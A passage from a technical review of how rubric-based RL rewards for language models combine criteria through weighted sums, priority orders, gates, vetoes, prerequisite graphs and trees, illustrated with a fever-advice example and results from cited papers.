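Gunjal and colleagues used labels instead. The model that wrote their rubrics marked each criterion as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the team converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (They worded pitfalls positively, so avoiding one earns points.) They told the model that a response missing an Essential criterion is invalid, but the weighted sum only lowers its reward. Their medical rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, and with the team's overall mix of labels, missing one Essential criterion would lower the reward by about 18%. Meeting one more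 Important and one more Optional criterion would fully offset that loss.

In the fever rubric, B and C tie at 0.57 if C1 is Essential, C4 (warning signs) is Important, and the other two criteria are Optional. The instructions also asked for numerical weights, with 5 for Essential, 3 or 4 for Important, and 1 or 2 for Optional. B beats C by 8 points to 7 with the higher number in each range, but loses by 5 to 6 with the lower. Two writers could therefore follow the same instructions and agree on every label, yet produce rubrics with different maximisers.

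Even so, the labels brought little benefit in an experiment with HealthBench prompts. A model trained with all the labelled criteria scored 37.2%, one trained without the labels scored 38.8%, and one trained with only the Essential criteria scored 34.9%. A similar set-up elsewhere in the paper scored 35.9%, so differences of one or two points are probably not meaningful, but the results don't show that the labels helped.

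*From Structure to Validity* (2026) likewise found that, for evaluation, no other way of weighting and combining scores was consistently more accurate than a flat sum with importance scores from 1 to 5. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed throughout the comparison. With one judge, a different weighting was 0.27 percentage points more accurate than the flat sum, and with another the flat sum was the most accurate.

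These results are consistent with the fever example. Positive weights affect the order of two responses only when each meets a criterion that the other misses. If most pairs in a test have one response that is better on nearly every criterion, changing the weights will barely affect accuracy. But training can move the policy towards the unusual responses for which the weights matter. How often that happens is an empirical question that can't be settled by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of responses.

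Another approach is to fit the weights to examples. In their 2024 work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues chose weights so that the total ranked sample responses in the desired order. Unlike assigning labels or points, this tests the weights against whole responses. But the fitted weights depend on which responses are in the sample. If it included all four fever answers, the fit could match the expert's ranking only by penalising feeding advice and warning signs taken together. If it left out D, positive weights would suffice, but the reward would rank D first if the policy later learned to write it.

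### When equal weights do not count equally

A criterion's effective weight can also differ from its assigned weight. Some judges return a continuous score, such as the logarithm of the ratio of the judge's probability for "Yes" to its probability for "No". Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as its average score on responses that truly meet it minus its average score on those that don't. The effective weight is the assigned weight multiplied by this gain, so with equal assigned weights, a criterion on which the judge is very confident counts for more than one on which it is less confident.

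Yes-or-no verdicts only partly avoid this. If a judge detects emergency advice in 60% of the answers that contain it and wrongly detects it in 10% of those that don't, C1 has a gain of 0.5, so it counts for half its assigned weight. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.71, but it varied considerably between criteria.

Rescaling each criterion to equalize the gains made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels, which are unavailable in normal training. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

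Unequal gains can also help. The team split the reward difference between two responses into parts due to the number of criteria each response meets, the unequal gains, and the remaining errors. The judge's original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favoured the response that met more criteria, and 86.4% when they favoured the other response. The team therefore left the gains unequal and limited how far any one criterion can separate two responses. Among the methods they compared, this gave the best rankings and the best trained model on a writing benchmark.

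However, "correct" here means that the response meeting more criteria ranks higher. These experiments measure how well a noisy judge recovers an equally weighted count. Even if the judge counted perfectly, answer B would still beat answer C.

### Inferring weights from the pattern of verdicts

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use the verdicts to estimate how much each criterion reveals about quality. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), adapts a model from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers.

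RRT assumes that each response has a single hidden quality z. Each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, hence the name "two-parameter" model. The probability that a response meets the criterion is

Pⱼ = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so a response whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance of meeting the criterion. High discrimination makes the chance rise steeply around that point, so the verdict is strong evidence of whether the response is above or below it. When discrimination is low, good and bad responses meet the criterion almost equally often.

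A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion. RRT then finds the value of z that best fits both the full set of a response's verdicts and a prior assumption that most responses are near average quality. GRPO uses this value as the reward. After each training step, RRT updates the network to fit the new verdicts.

To see where discrimination enters, treat a weighted sum as an estimate of quality. Extra weight on a criterion adds signal, because the probability of meeting it rises with quality, and it adds noise, because the verdict is partly chance. The estimate has the best ratio of signal to noise when

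weight ∝ aⱼF′(uⱼ) / [Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)], where uⱼ = aⱼ(z − bⱼ)

The numerator is the rate at which the probability rises with quality, and the denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict. If F is the logistic curve, F′ equals Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ), and the fraction reduces to aⱼ. RRT would then rank responses exactly as a weighted sum does, with the discriminations as weights.

Yazdani and colleagues instead use the normal cumulative distribution function, for which the terms don't cancel. The best weight then also depends on the criterion's difficulty and the response's quality. If a response had a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, success shifts the estimate nine times as much as failure would, while at 90% failure shifts it more. They prove that when two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed weights are best at every level of quality.

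In practice, this mostly breaks ties between responses that meet the same number of criteria. With all discriminations set to 1, the normal curve separated 83.3% of these tied pairs on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts. It can also rank a response above one that meets more criteria, but only in extreme cases. Suppose one response meets only a hard criterion and another meets only two criteria of average difficulty. With equal discriminations and a prior standard deviation of 1, the first response scores higher only if the hard criterion's difficulty is at least about 3.9 standard deviations above average.

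In their main experiment, Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with either RRT or the ordinary weighted sum, using the same data, judge and GRPO implementation. They measured the percentage of criteria that the trained model met and averaged it over four datasets. This macro criterion score was 1.7 points higher with RRT than with the weighted sum. They also grouped the medical and science criteria by how often the starting model missed them. RRT gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on the hard and very hard criteria.

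RRT also did better on the weighted sum itself. The starting model averaged 70.0% of the available points, the model trained to maximise that percentage reached 73.8%, and the model trained with RRT reached 75.5%. No policy can score higher on the weighted sum than the policy that maximises it, so RRT must have brought the model closer to that maximum. A likely reason is that RRT left fewer tied pairs, which gave GRPO more differences to learn from. The reduction ranged from 2% to 58% relative to the weighted sum, depending on the dataset and the model.

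The evidence is limited because each condition had only one training run. With two other starting models, RRT's macro criterion score was 0.2 points below the weighted sum's on one and 0.1 points above it on the other. Models trained with RRT gained 0.1 to 0.7 points on two outside benchmarks. The more dependable benefit may be that RRT needs fewer criteria judged, since the same parameters help choose which ones to judge. With only half of the criteria judged, RRT scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them judged.

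RRT doesn't correct the order of C and D. Yazdani and colleagues prove that meeting an additional criterion always raises the reward when the other verdicts and the parameters stay the same. RRT could also make compensation worse, because a criterion that discriminates well isn't necessarily important. Suppose the policy writes many home-care guides that meet C2, C3 and C4 together but rarely meet C1. Thoroughness best explains these verdicts, and meeting C1 is only weak evidence of thoroughness, so C1's estimated discrimination would probably be low. Yazdani and colleagues restrict the method to rubrics whose criteria all become more likely to be met as one shared quality rises, and the fever rubric doesn't satisfy that restriction. For rubrics with explicit trade-offs, they suggest using several separate qualities.

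### Separate verdicts or one rating for the whole list

A designer can avoid choosing a formula by asking the judge for one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with the weighted sum in the medical and science training described earlier. They added up separate verdicts using the label weights in one version, and had the judge rate each response from 1 to 10 against the whole list of criteria in the other. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and averaged the GPQA-Diamond results over ten runs.

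Both versions beat the starting model and its standard instruction-tuned variant, and the single rating did better overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on a judge's 1-to-10 rating without a rubric.

Another experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the rubric rewards in this table used the single rating.

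| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Adding a rubric helped the judge, raising its score by 8.1 points without a reference answer and by 4.2 points with one. These gains show the value of having criteria, but they don't show whether a judge combines criteria better than a formula does.

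The comparison between the two rubric versions bears on that question. The sum did worse, even though the test, HealthBench, favours sums because it also adds up points. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of aggregation. A judge giving one rating can take into account qualities that aren't on the list, such as emergency advice buried at the end, and may disregard the other criteria when a failure on one makes them irrelevant. It also assesses the criteria together, while the sum relied on separate checks and on weights the team chose by hand. Any of these differences could explain the single rating's advantage. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as brittle but easier to interpret and control, and leave the choice to practitioners.

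*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues for judging criteria one at a time. Suppose two stories differ in originality, which is one of K equally weighted criteria. In an overall comparison, that difference shrinks to 1/K of its size and is mixed with differences in style, coherence and the other criteria. The paper informally estimates that the dilution is of order 1/K² per criterion, or about a hundredth for ten criteria. It's also impossible to tell from an overall preference alone which criterion caused it.

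Part of this objection applies to the weighted sum too, because GRPO receives only the total and not each criterion's contribution. But with the sum, the judge assesses each criterion before the formula shrinks any differences, so a small difference in originality is less likely to be lost in the judge's noise.

*An Inspectable LLM Council* uses an intermediate design in which the judge receives the answer and all the criteria in one request but returns a separate grade and a short reason for each criterion. A formula then combines the grades. This gives the judge the full context and keeps the weights explicit, but the judge's assessment of the whole answer may influence every grade.

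### Rankings that no weights can produce

A weighted sum cannot express some preferences. Suppose a judge grades three responses from 0 to 1 on accuracy and clarity, and their scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). The first is accurate but unreadable, the second is clear but wrong, and the third is mediocre on both. A designer might reasonably prefer the third, but no positive weights give it the highest total.

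Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and clarity. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, with neither weight negative, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. At least one of the first two is always 0.5 or more, so the third response never wins. If the reward is instead the product of the two scores, the rewards are 0, 0 and 0.2025, and the third response wins.

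The result depends on where the third response lies. At (0.55, 0.55), it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. If we plot every response as a point, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and clarity on the vertical, and stretch a rubber band around all the points, a weighted sum can pick out only responses on the band. If no weight is negative, it can pick out only those on the band's upper-right side. The point (0.45, 0.45) is a corner of the band, but it is on the lower-left side, just below the straight line between the other two.

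With yes-or-no verdicts, weights are more flexible for a single prompt. For any response that no other response matches or beats on every criterion, some weights give it the highest total. One such choice is a weight of 1 for each criterion the response meets and almost 0 for the rest. But the designer must know in advance which response to select, and the same weights may be wrong for other prompts.

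Even with yes-or-no verdicts, a weighted sum can't produce every ranking. Suppose a rubric for a parent's question about medicine has four criteria, which check whether the answer recommends medicine A, recommends medicine B, gives a dose of 5 ml, and gives a dose of 10 ml. The correct answers are A with 5 ml and B with 10 ml, and swapping the doses makes both answers dangerous. The scores of the two correct answers add up to the sum of all four weights, and so do the scores of the two dangerous ones. So no choice of weights can score both correct answers above both dangerous ones.

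The sum fails here because the right dose depends on which medicine the answer recommends. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects more generally that a flat sum treats the rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores dependencies among criteria. The writer could solve this case by bundling each medicine with its dose, using one criterion for "A at 5 ml" and another for "B at 10 ml". The usual advice is to test one thing per criterion, but splitting this requirement would give a response credit for parts that are useless or harmful on their own.

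### When the policy can randomise

A policy can choose randomly between responses. If it gives the accurate response half the time and the clear one the other half, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which are higher on both criteria than the mediocre response's (0.45, 0.45). A designer who cares only about averages over many users therefore has no reason to want the mediocre response. But each user receives only one answer, and under this policy that answer is either unreadable or wrong.

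A weighted sum gives the same result whether the designer adds the criteria for each response and then averages over responses, or averages each criterion first and then adds. With a product, the order matters. If the designer multiplies the scores for each response and then averages, the mixture scores 0 and the mediocre response scores 0.2025. If the designer averages each criterion first and then multiplies, the mixture scores 0.25 and wins. Rubric training usually gives each response its own reward, which corresponds to multiplying before averaging.

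Because of the same property, the expected reward doesn't show whether a policy meets its criteria in the same answers. Suppose one policy meets two criteria in half of its answers and neither in the rest, while another meets exactly one in every answer. With a weight of 0.5 on each criterion, both policies have an expected reward of 0.5. If an answer is useful only when it meets both criteria, half of the first policy's answers are useful and none of the second's are.

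A designer who wants the policy to write a 70–30 mixture of the accurate response and the clear one can't get it by adjusting the weights alone. With equal weights, both responses and every mixture of them have the same expected reward, so the reward doesn't determine how often the policy should write each one. If the weight on accuracy rises to 0.51, the only optimal policy is to write the accurate response every time.

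The KL penalty removes this sudden jump. If the reference model gives all three responses equal probability, the weights are equal and β is 0.1, the KL-regularised optimal policy produces the accurate and clear responses 38% of the time each and the mediocre one 23%. Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.55 changes these shares to 58% for the accurate response and 21% for each of the others. If the reward is instead the product of each response's scores, the optimal policy produces the mediocre response 79% of the time.

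## Combining criteria by priority, gates and hierarchies

In a weighted sum, minor criteria can make up for a missed one, even one that Gunjal and colleagues labelled "Essential". To prevent this, designers can rank the criteria by priority, withhold reward until a response passes the important ones, or make some criteria depend on others.

### Lexicographic order and steep weights

Lexicographic order ranks responses the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first. When two responses are compared, the one that meets the highest-priority criterion on which their verdicts differ ranks higher, regardless of the verdicts on lower-priority criteria. In the fever rubric, with priority running from C1 to C4, answer A beats answer B because only A tells the parent to seek emergency care, even though B meets the other three criteria.

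If every verdict is "met" or "not met", a weighted sum can reproduce this order for single responses, but each weight must be larger than the sum of all the weights below it. If two responses first differ on criterion k, the one that meets it gains wₖ, and the other can gain at most the sum of the lower weights, which is less. The smallest whole-number weights that work for four criteria are 8, 4, 2 and 1. With these weights divided by their total of 15, A scores 0.53, B 0.47, C 0.80 and D 1.00.

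So A now beats B, which it didn't with equal weights. D still wins, as it does with any positive weights, because no criterion forbids burying the emergency advice. But the KL-regularised optimum improves. With a uniform reference model and β of 0.5, it produces B 14% of the time instead of 28%, and its average score from the expert rises from 0.48 to 0.62, above the reference model's 0.58.

Steep weights become impractical for long rubrics. With 11 criteria, about the average for HealthBench, the top weight is 1,024 and the lowest criterion is worth 0.05% of the reward. At a β of 0.1, meeting that criterion makes a response only 0.5% more likely than an otherwise identical one. Designers can avoid this by putting several criteria on the same level. If five minor criteria are worth 1 point each, an important criterion needs only 6 points to outweigh them all.

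The top criterion needs a larger weight when criteria are graded. If a judge grades each criterion from 0 to 4, one step on the top criterion is worth a quarter of its weight, so that weight has to exceed four times the sum of the lower weights. If the score is continuous, no finite weight is large enough, because two responses can differ on the top criterion by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Sorting responses instead of adding points

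GRPO compares responses within a group, so a developer can sort the group and use each response's position as its reward. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with checkable answers, sorting by correctness, then by length with shorter responses first, then by a reward model's ranking.

They measure length in coarse bins. Without bins, two correct responses would rarely tie on length, so the reward model's ranking would almost never matter. Any finely graded criterion near the top of a lexicographic order makes the criteria below it nearly irrelevant in the same way. Even with bins, the highest-ranked response is always in the shortest bin that contains a correct answer, so a terse correct answer outranks a slightly longer one with a better explanation if the longer one falls in the next bin.

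One version of the method keeps the correctness score, which is 0 or 1, and adds a limited bonus for rank:

reward = correctness + τ × tanh(r_max/rank − 1)

The function tanh never exceeds 1, so if τ is at most 1, no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. With eight ranks, the formula gives the best response almost exactly τ, the next one 0.995τ, the fourth 0.76τ and the last nothing. The bonus therefore barely separates the two best responses and mostly separates those in the lower half, although the team describes it as a strong incentive for top-ranked responses.

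### Why the priority fails for averages

Steep weights guarantee the right order between single responses, but training raises a policy's average reward. Suppose one policy meets C1 in 90% of its answers and always meets the other three criteria. With weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, it earns an average of 0.9 × 8 + 7 = 14.2 points out of 15. A second policy meets C1 in 95% of its answers but never meets the other criteria, so it averages 7.6. The weighted sum ranks the first policy higher, even though the second would rank higher if C1 had strict priority.

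Raising the weight on C1 above 140 corrects this comparison, because the five-percentage-point difference in the rates then outweighs the other 7 points. But if the rates were 90% and 90.01%, the weight would have to exceed 70,000, and any fixed weight fails when the difference is small enough. This is because average reward changes gradually with the rates, while a lexicographic ranking reverses as soon as one policy's rate exceeds the other's.

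*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version for Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and the action taken in it. The result covers rules that rank policies using the expected total each policy earns on several such rewards. If any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking of all policies as the rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Lexicographic priority therefore has no single-reward equivalent, except in degenerate cases, such as when all the rewards rank the policies identically. The same is true of ranking policies by their worst reward, counting how many rewards reach a threshold, and maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

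The theorem is about ranking all policies, not just finding the best one. Skalse and Abate point out that a single reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if it always acts the same way in the same state. Steep weights in a rubric therefore still select the lexicographically best response to each prompt, if the policy can give that response every time. The failure with averages matters for the KL-regularised optimum, which spreads its probability over many responses, and for trained policies, which are never perfect. Skalse and Abate study the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in complex problems.

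The theorem also covers only rules that start from each reward's average. A rule that combines the verdicts on each response before averaging, as a gate does, defines a single reward.

Strict priority between averages isn't obviously desirable, since few designers would give up all advice on temperature, feeding and warning signs to raise the rate of emergency advice from 90% to 90.01%. For those who do want it, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, provide algorithms that keep the rewards separate and maximise the most important one, then maximise the next among the policies that achieve that maximum, and so on. The paper proves that these algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies and uses them to impose safety constraints. A standard rubric pipeline would need changes to use them, because it gives GRPO only one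 number per response.

### Gates on essential criteria

A gate multiplies the weighted sum by a factor m, which is 1 if the response passes the essential criteria and 0 if it doesn't:

reward = m × Σ wᵢsᵢ

A softer gate caps the reward instead of removing it. For the fever answers, the cap applies to any answer that gives the emergency advice late, which only D does. The table applies several rules to these answers. Its last two columns describe the KL-regularised optimum for a uniform reference model and β of 0.5.

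| Rule | A | B | C | D | Share of B | Average expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 28% | 0.48 |
| Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 14% | 0.62 |
| Equal weights, gate on C1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 8% | 0.61 |
| Weights 8, 4, 2, 1, late advice capped at 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 19% | 0.66 |
| Same weights and cap, gate on C1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 9% | 0.75 |

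A gate never raises a reward, and it doesn't change the reward of a response that passes. So it changes which response is best only if the response with the highest plain sum fails the gate. D passes, so it is still the best. If the policy can't write D, B has the highest equally weighted sum, but it fails the gate, and C has the highest gated reward.

Only the rules with a cap put C first, because only they include the missing criterion about where the advice appears. With the steep weights, the cap reproduces the expert's full order of C, A, D, B. The KL-regularised optimal policy still produces B 19% of the time, because B's reward is only slightly below A's and D's. The gate on C1 leaves the order unchanged but widens that difference, which reduces B's share to 9%. Only caps between 0.47 and 0.53 give the right order here, so choosing 0.5 depends on knowing the expert's scores.

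The main drawback of a gate is that it weakens the learning signal. All responses that fail the gate earn the same reward, so GRPO gives a nearly adequate answer the same advantage as a useless one. If the policy meets C1 in 5% of its answers and the trainer samples eight per prompt, 66% of groups contain no answer that passes, and the policy learns nothing from them. The policy would still learn something from those groups under a plain sum, though it might only learn to write a better home-care guide that still fails C1.

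*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional, with a weight from 1 to 3. The reward is zero if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or below 1 on two or more of them. It is also zero if the response gets stuck in a repetition loop or mixes languages. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of all the scores.

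Before applying the gate, the team stretches the judge's raw scores for each criterion within a group, because many criteria produce scores in a narrow range. For example, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9 on text similarity. The stretched scores range from 0.5 to 1 if all the raw scores are above a threshold, and from 0 to 1 if some are above it and some below.

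Stretching can leave a strong response with no reward. Suppose there are two essential criteria with continuous scores, and all eight responses score above 0.9 on both. After stretching, only the best response on each criterion scores 1. A response that comes second on both now has two partial scores, so it earns nothing, although in a weaker group it could come first and earn nearly full marks. This example follows from the published formulas, and the team doesn't report how often such cases occur. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the problem because stretching leaves them unchanged.

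Gates also make the judge's errors more serious. If the judge wrongly fails one essential criterion, the response loses its whole reward, and if it wrongly passes one, a bad response gets through the gate. The team's trained judge scored 95.0% of criteria correctly, but with about three criteria per response, it scored every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of responses. On responses designed to win undeserved credit, its false-positive rate was 18.0%.

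The main experiment compared this reward with one that checks only the final answer. The team trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on three collections of prompts and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5.

| Training prompts | Final answer only | Rubric with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

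The rubric did better every time, and its scores declined less over longer training on many benchmarks. For both methods, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so the trained models' scores are probably a little too high.

These results don't show whether the gate helped, because the rubric version also added criteria beyond the final answer, stretched the scores, and checked responses differently, and no run removed only the gate. Yu and colleagues also trained only on prompts where at least one of eight sampled responses earned no credit on an essential criterion. This guaranteed failures for the gate to act on, at least early in training, so the gate might matter much less on an unfiltered set.

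### Vetoes and all-or-nothing groups

A veto is a gate that a response fails by doing something forbidden. *CARE* (2026), a method that revises its rubrics during training, adds criteria designed to block reward hacking and computes

reward = r × Π sⱼ

Here r is the ordinary rubric reward, and sⱼ is 1 if the response respects prohibition j and 0 otherwise, so one violation makes the product zero. According to *CARE*, earlier systems have effective rewards of this kind, including one by Huang and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025).

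*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, combines a veto with partial credit. Its reward is α × (final answer correct) + (1 − α) × (weighted share of positive criteria met), with α between 0 and 1. A confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels both parts, even if the final answer is correct.

The fever example shows how a veto differs from a negative weight. When recommending aspirin carried a penalty of 2 points, a version of B that recommended it still earned 0.25, as much as A, but a veto gives it zero. If some response without a violation earns a positive reward, no response with a violation can maximise the reward.

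A veto and a gate on an essential criterion have the same formula, but they usually affect learning differently. A starting policy often fails a difficult requirement in every sample but rarely breaks every prohibition in every sample, so vetoes are less likely to leave a group with no reward differences to learn from. The greater danger with vetoes is that the judge reports a violation where there is none. If a rubric has ten vetoes, each with an independent 2% chance of such a false alarm, about 18% of flawless answers get zero reward.

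All-or-nothing groups apply the same multiplication to part of a rubric. The reward counts a group of criteria only if the response meets every member. This appears to solve the medicine problem that no weights could solve, in which 5 ml is the right dose of medicine A and 10 ml is the right dose of medicine B. The reward would be

reward = s_A × s_5ml + s_B × s_10ml

Both correct answers earn 1, and both answers with the wrong dose earn 0. However, a response that recommends both medicines with their doses swapped meets all four criteria and earns 2, because the separate verdicts don't record which dose goes with which medicine. A single criterion for "A at 5 ml" is still safer than a group with one criterion for the medicine and another for the dose.

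Grouping criteria also removes partial credit. If a policy meets each of a group's four criteria half the time, independently, it earns the group's points in one of 16 answers on average. Meeting one more criterion brings no extra reward unless the answer then meets all four.

### Prerequisite graphs

Often only some criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence well makes little sense if the evidence is wrong, but an unrelated criterion about tone should still count. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues record these dependencies in a graph. An arrow from a parent criterion to a child criterion means that the child's points depend on the parent.

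GEAR links parent criteria to child criteria with three kinds of arrow. When a response fails the parent, the child keeps 60% of its credit if the arrow is a weak prerequisite and 20% if it is a strong one. With an activation arrow, the child keeps no credit, because it applies only when the parent's condition holds. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy might apply only if the conversation mentions a pregnancy.

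The judge returns a probability pᵢ that a response meets criterion i. GEAR works down the graph from the criteria without parents and adjusts each probability:

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ)

The product runs over the parents j of criterion i, and λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that remains when parent j fails. The reward is the usual weighted sum with qᵢ in place of pᵢ. If every λ is 1, the reward reduces to the usual weighted sum. If every λ is 0 and the verdicts are yes or no, the parents act as gates.

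In the fever rubric, C1 could be a strong prerequisite for the other three criteria. With equal weights and certain verdicts, B would score 3 × 0.2/4 = 0.15, less than A's 0.25. With weak prerequisites, B would score 0.45, still more than A. If the judge gives C1 a probability of 0.5, each criterion with C1 as a strong prerequisite keeps 60% of its credit, whereas with a gate C1 would have to count as either met or not met. D meets every criterion, so it gets full marks under any prerequisite graph.

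The formula can create a bad incentive when the child is a penalty. Suppose the parent is worth 1 point and is a strong prerequisite for a violation that costs 3. A response that meets the parent and commits the violation scores 1 − 3 = −2, while one that fails the parent and commits the same violation scores −0.6. A policy that commits the violation can therefore score higher by also failing the more basic requirement. A response that avoids the violation still scores best, so the problem affects the learning signal more than the optimal policy. This example is also calculated from the formula. The graph-building rules allow an arrow from a core criterion to a penalty, but the paper doesn't report a policy that exploited one.

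Before training, Lv and colleagues had a language model build each graph from only the prompt and the rubric. They then trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only how the reward combined the verdicts. The scores below are averages across the three benchmarks and three training runs. For "Conditions written into criteria", the team added each prerequisite to the wording of the child criterion and then used the plain sum.

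| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph with strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates did worse than a plain sum, which ignores the dependencies, on all three benchmarks and with both models. The differences were several times the standard deviation between runs. A graph with randomly rearranged arrows also did slightly worse than the plain sum, so suppressing credit isn't useful in itself.

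The team blames strict gating's poor results on noisy verdicts, and another of its experiments supports this. When the team strengthened GEAR's suppression so that strong prerequisites left almost nothing and weak ones left 13%, the average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.6 to 68.0, still 4 points better than with strict gates. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from turning an uncertain probability into a yes or no, though the remaining 13% may also have helped.

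Strict gates also removed credit that responses had earned. When the judge considered both the parent and the child more likely met than not, strict gates kept only 19% of the child's credit, and GEAR kept 27%. These figures are surprisingly low, since 70% of dependent criteria have only one parent. Presumably failures further up the graph closed many of the gates. In a smaller set of cases labelled by people, strict gates kept 23% and GEAR kept 65%.

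Rewording the criteria is much simpler than using GEAR and achieved more than half of its gain. For example, a designer could replace "explains how to take the baby's temperature" with "tells the parent to seek emergency care and explains how to take the baby's temperature".

The results don't show that GEAR has a better optimum than the plain sum. HealthBench also adds up points, so the policy that maximises the plain sum would score highest on it. GEAR's advantage there must therefore come from more effective learning, better generalisation to new prompts, or less exploitation of the training judge's mistakes (a larger model judged the final answers). In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't tied, so the improvement isn't limited to automatic scores.

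The graphs contain some errors. Annotators checked 180 arrows and accepted 91.7%, but nobody measured how many dependencies the graph builder missed. GEAR also can't represent alternatives, such as two treatments that are each acceptable but shouldn't appear together.

### Rubric trees

A tree groups criteria under broader headings without making any of them a condition for the rest. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate research papers, uses trees containing 8,316 individual requirements across 20 papers. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The judge grades only the requirements at the ends of the branches. Each node's weight gives its importance relative to the other nodes under the same heading.

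A leaf's overall weight is its share of the weight among its siblings, multiplied by the corresponding share for each heading above it. The total score is an ordinary weighted sum of the leaf scores. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which extends this kind of test to other sciences, uses such weights directly and calls them "effective hierarchical weights".

Suppose the fever rubric has two headings, "urgency" with weight 2 and "home care" with weight 1. C1 is the only leaf under urgency, and the other three criteria have equal weights under home care. C1 then has an effective weight of 2/3 and each of the others has 1/9. A earns 0.67, B 0.33, C 0.78 and D 1.00.

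Splitting a criterion in a tree also doesn't accidentally add weight to its heading. If someone divides the feeding criterion into three more detailed ones and keeps them under home care, the total weight of home care stays the same.

A tree still allows compensation between criteria. With the two headings weighted equally, A and B would tie at 0.5. The tree has the same maximiser and learning signal as a flat sum with the effective weights. Designers often want compensation when the task is to replicate research. In *PAPERBENCHX*, a missing result affects only the requirements that depend on it, so a system that completes half of a long project still earns credit for that half.

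### Constraints with a multiplier

A designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable failure rate than a weight. The problem is then to maximise the expected reward while meeting C1 in at least a share c of answers. A common method adds a term with a multiplier μ, which can't be negative:

expected reward + μ × (share of answers that meet C1 − c)

Training raises μ while the share is below c and lowers it while the share is above c. At any moment, the formula is a weighted sum with extra weight μ on C1. Because μ changes with the policy, the method can handle an objective that, by Skalse and Abate's theorem, no fixed reward can express.

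With equal weights in the fever example, the KL-regularised optimum meets C1 in 72% of its answers. Raising that to 95% requires a multiplier of 0.99, which increases the weight of C1 from 0.25 to 1.24. The average expert's score is then 0.62, about the same as with steep weights or a gate. D is still the most common answer, at 60%.

This approach keeps more of the learning signal than a gate does, because responses that fail C1 still differ in reward. But it allows some failures by design. If the designer averages the rate over all prompts and 5% of them concern newborn babies, a policy can satisfy the constraint while missing all of those emergencies. A separate constraint for each important type of prompt would prevent this, but the designer would have to estimate each rate from fewer samples. If the policy can't reach the required rate, μ keeps growing until the other criteria hardly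 matter.

### A formula that reverses the intended priority

Even a simple priority rule can go wrong when someone writes it as a formula. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write research proposals, using a judge with nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in existing work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks, and a sound method. The four secondary criteria cover layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper calls its reward lexicographic and defines it as follows:

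- If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets.
- Otherwise, the reward is the number of all criteria it meets, primary and secondary.

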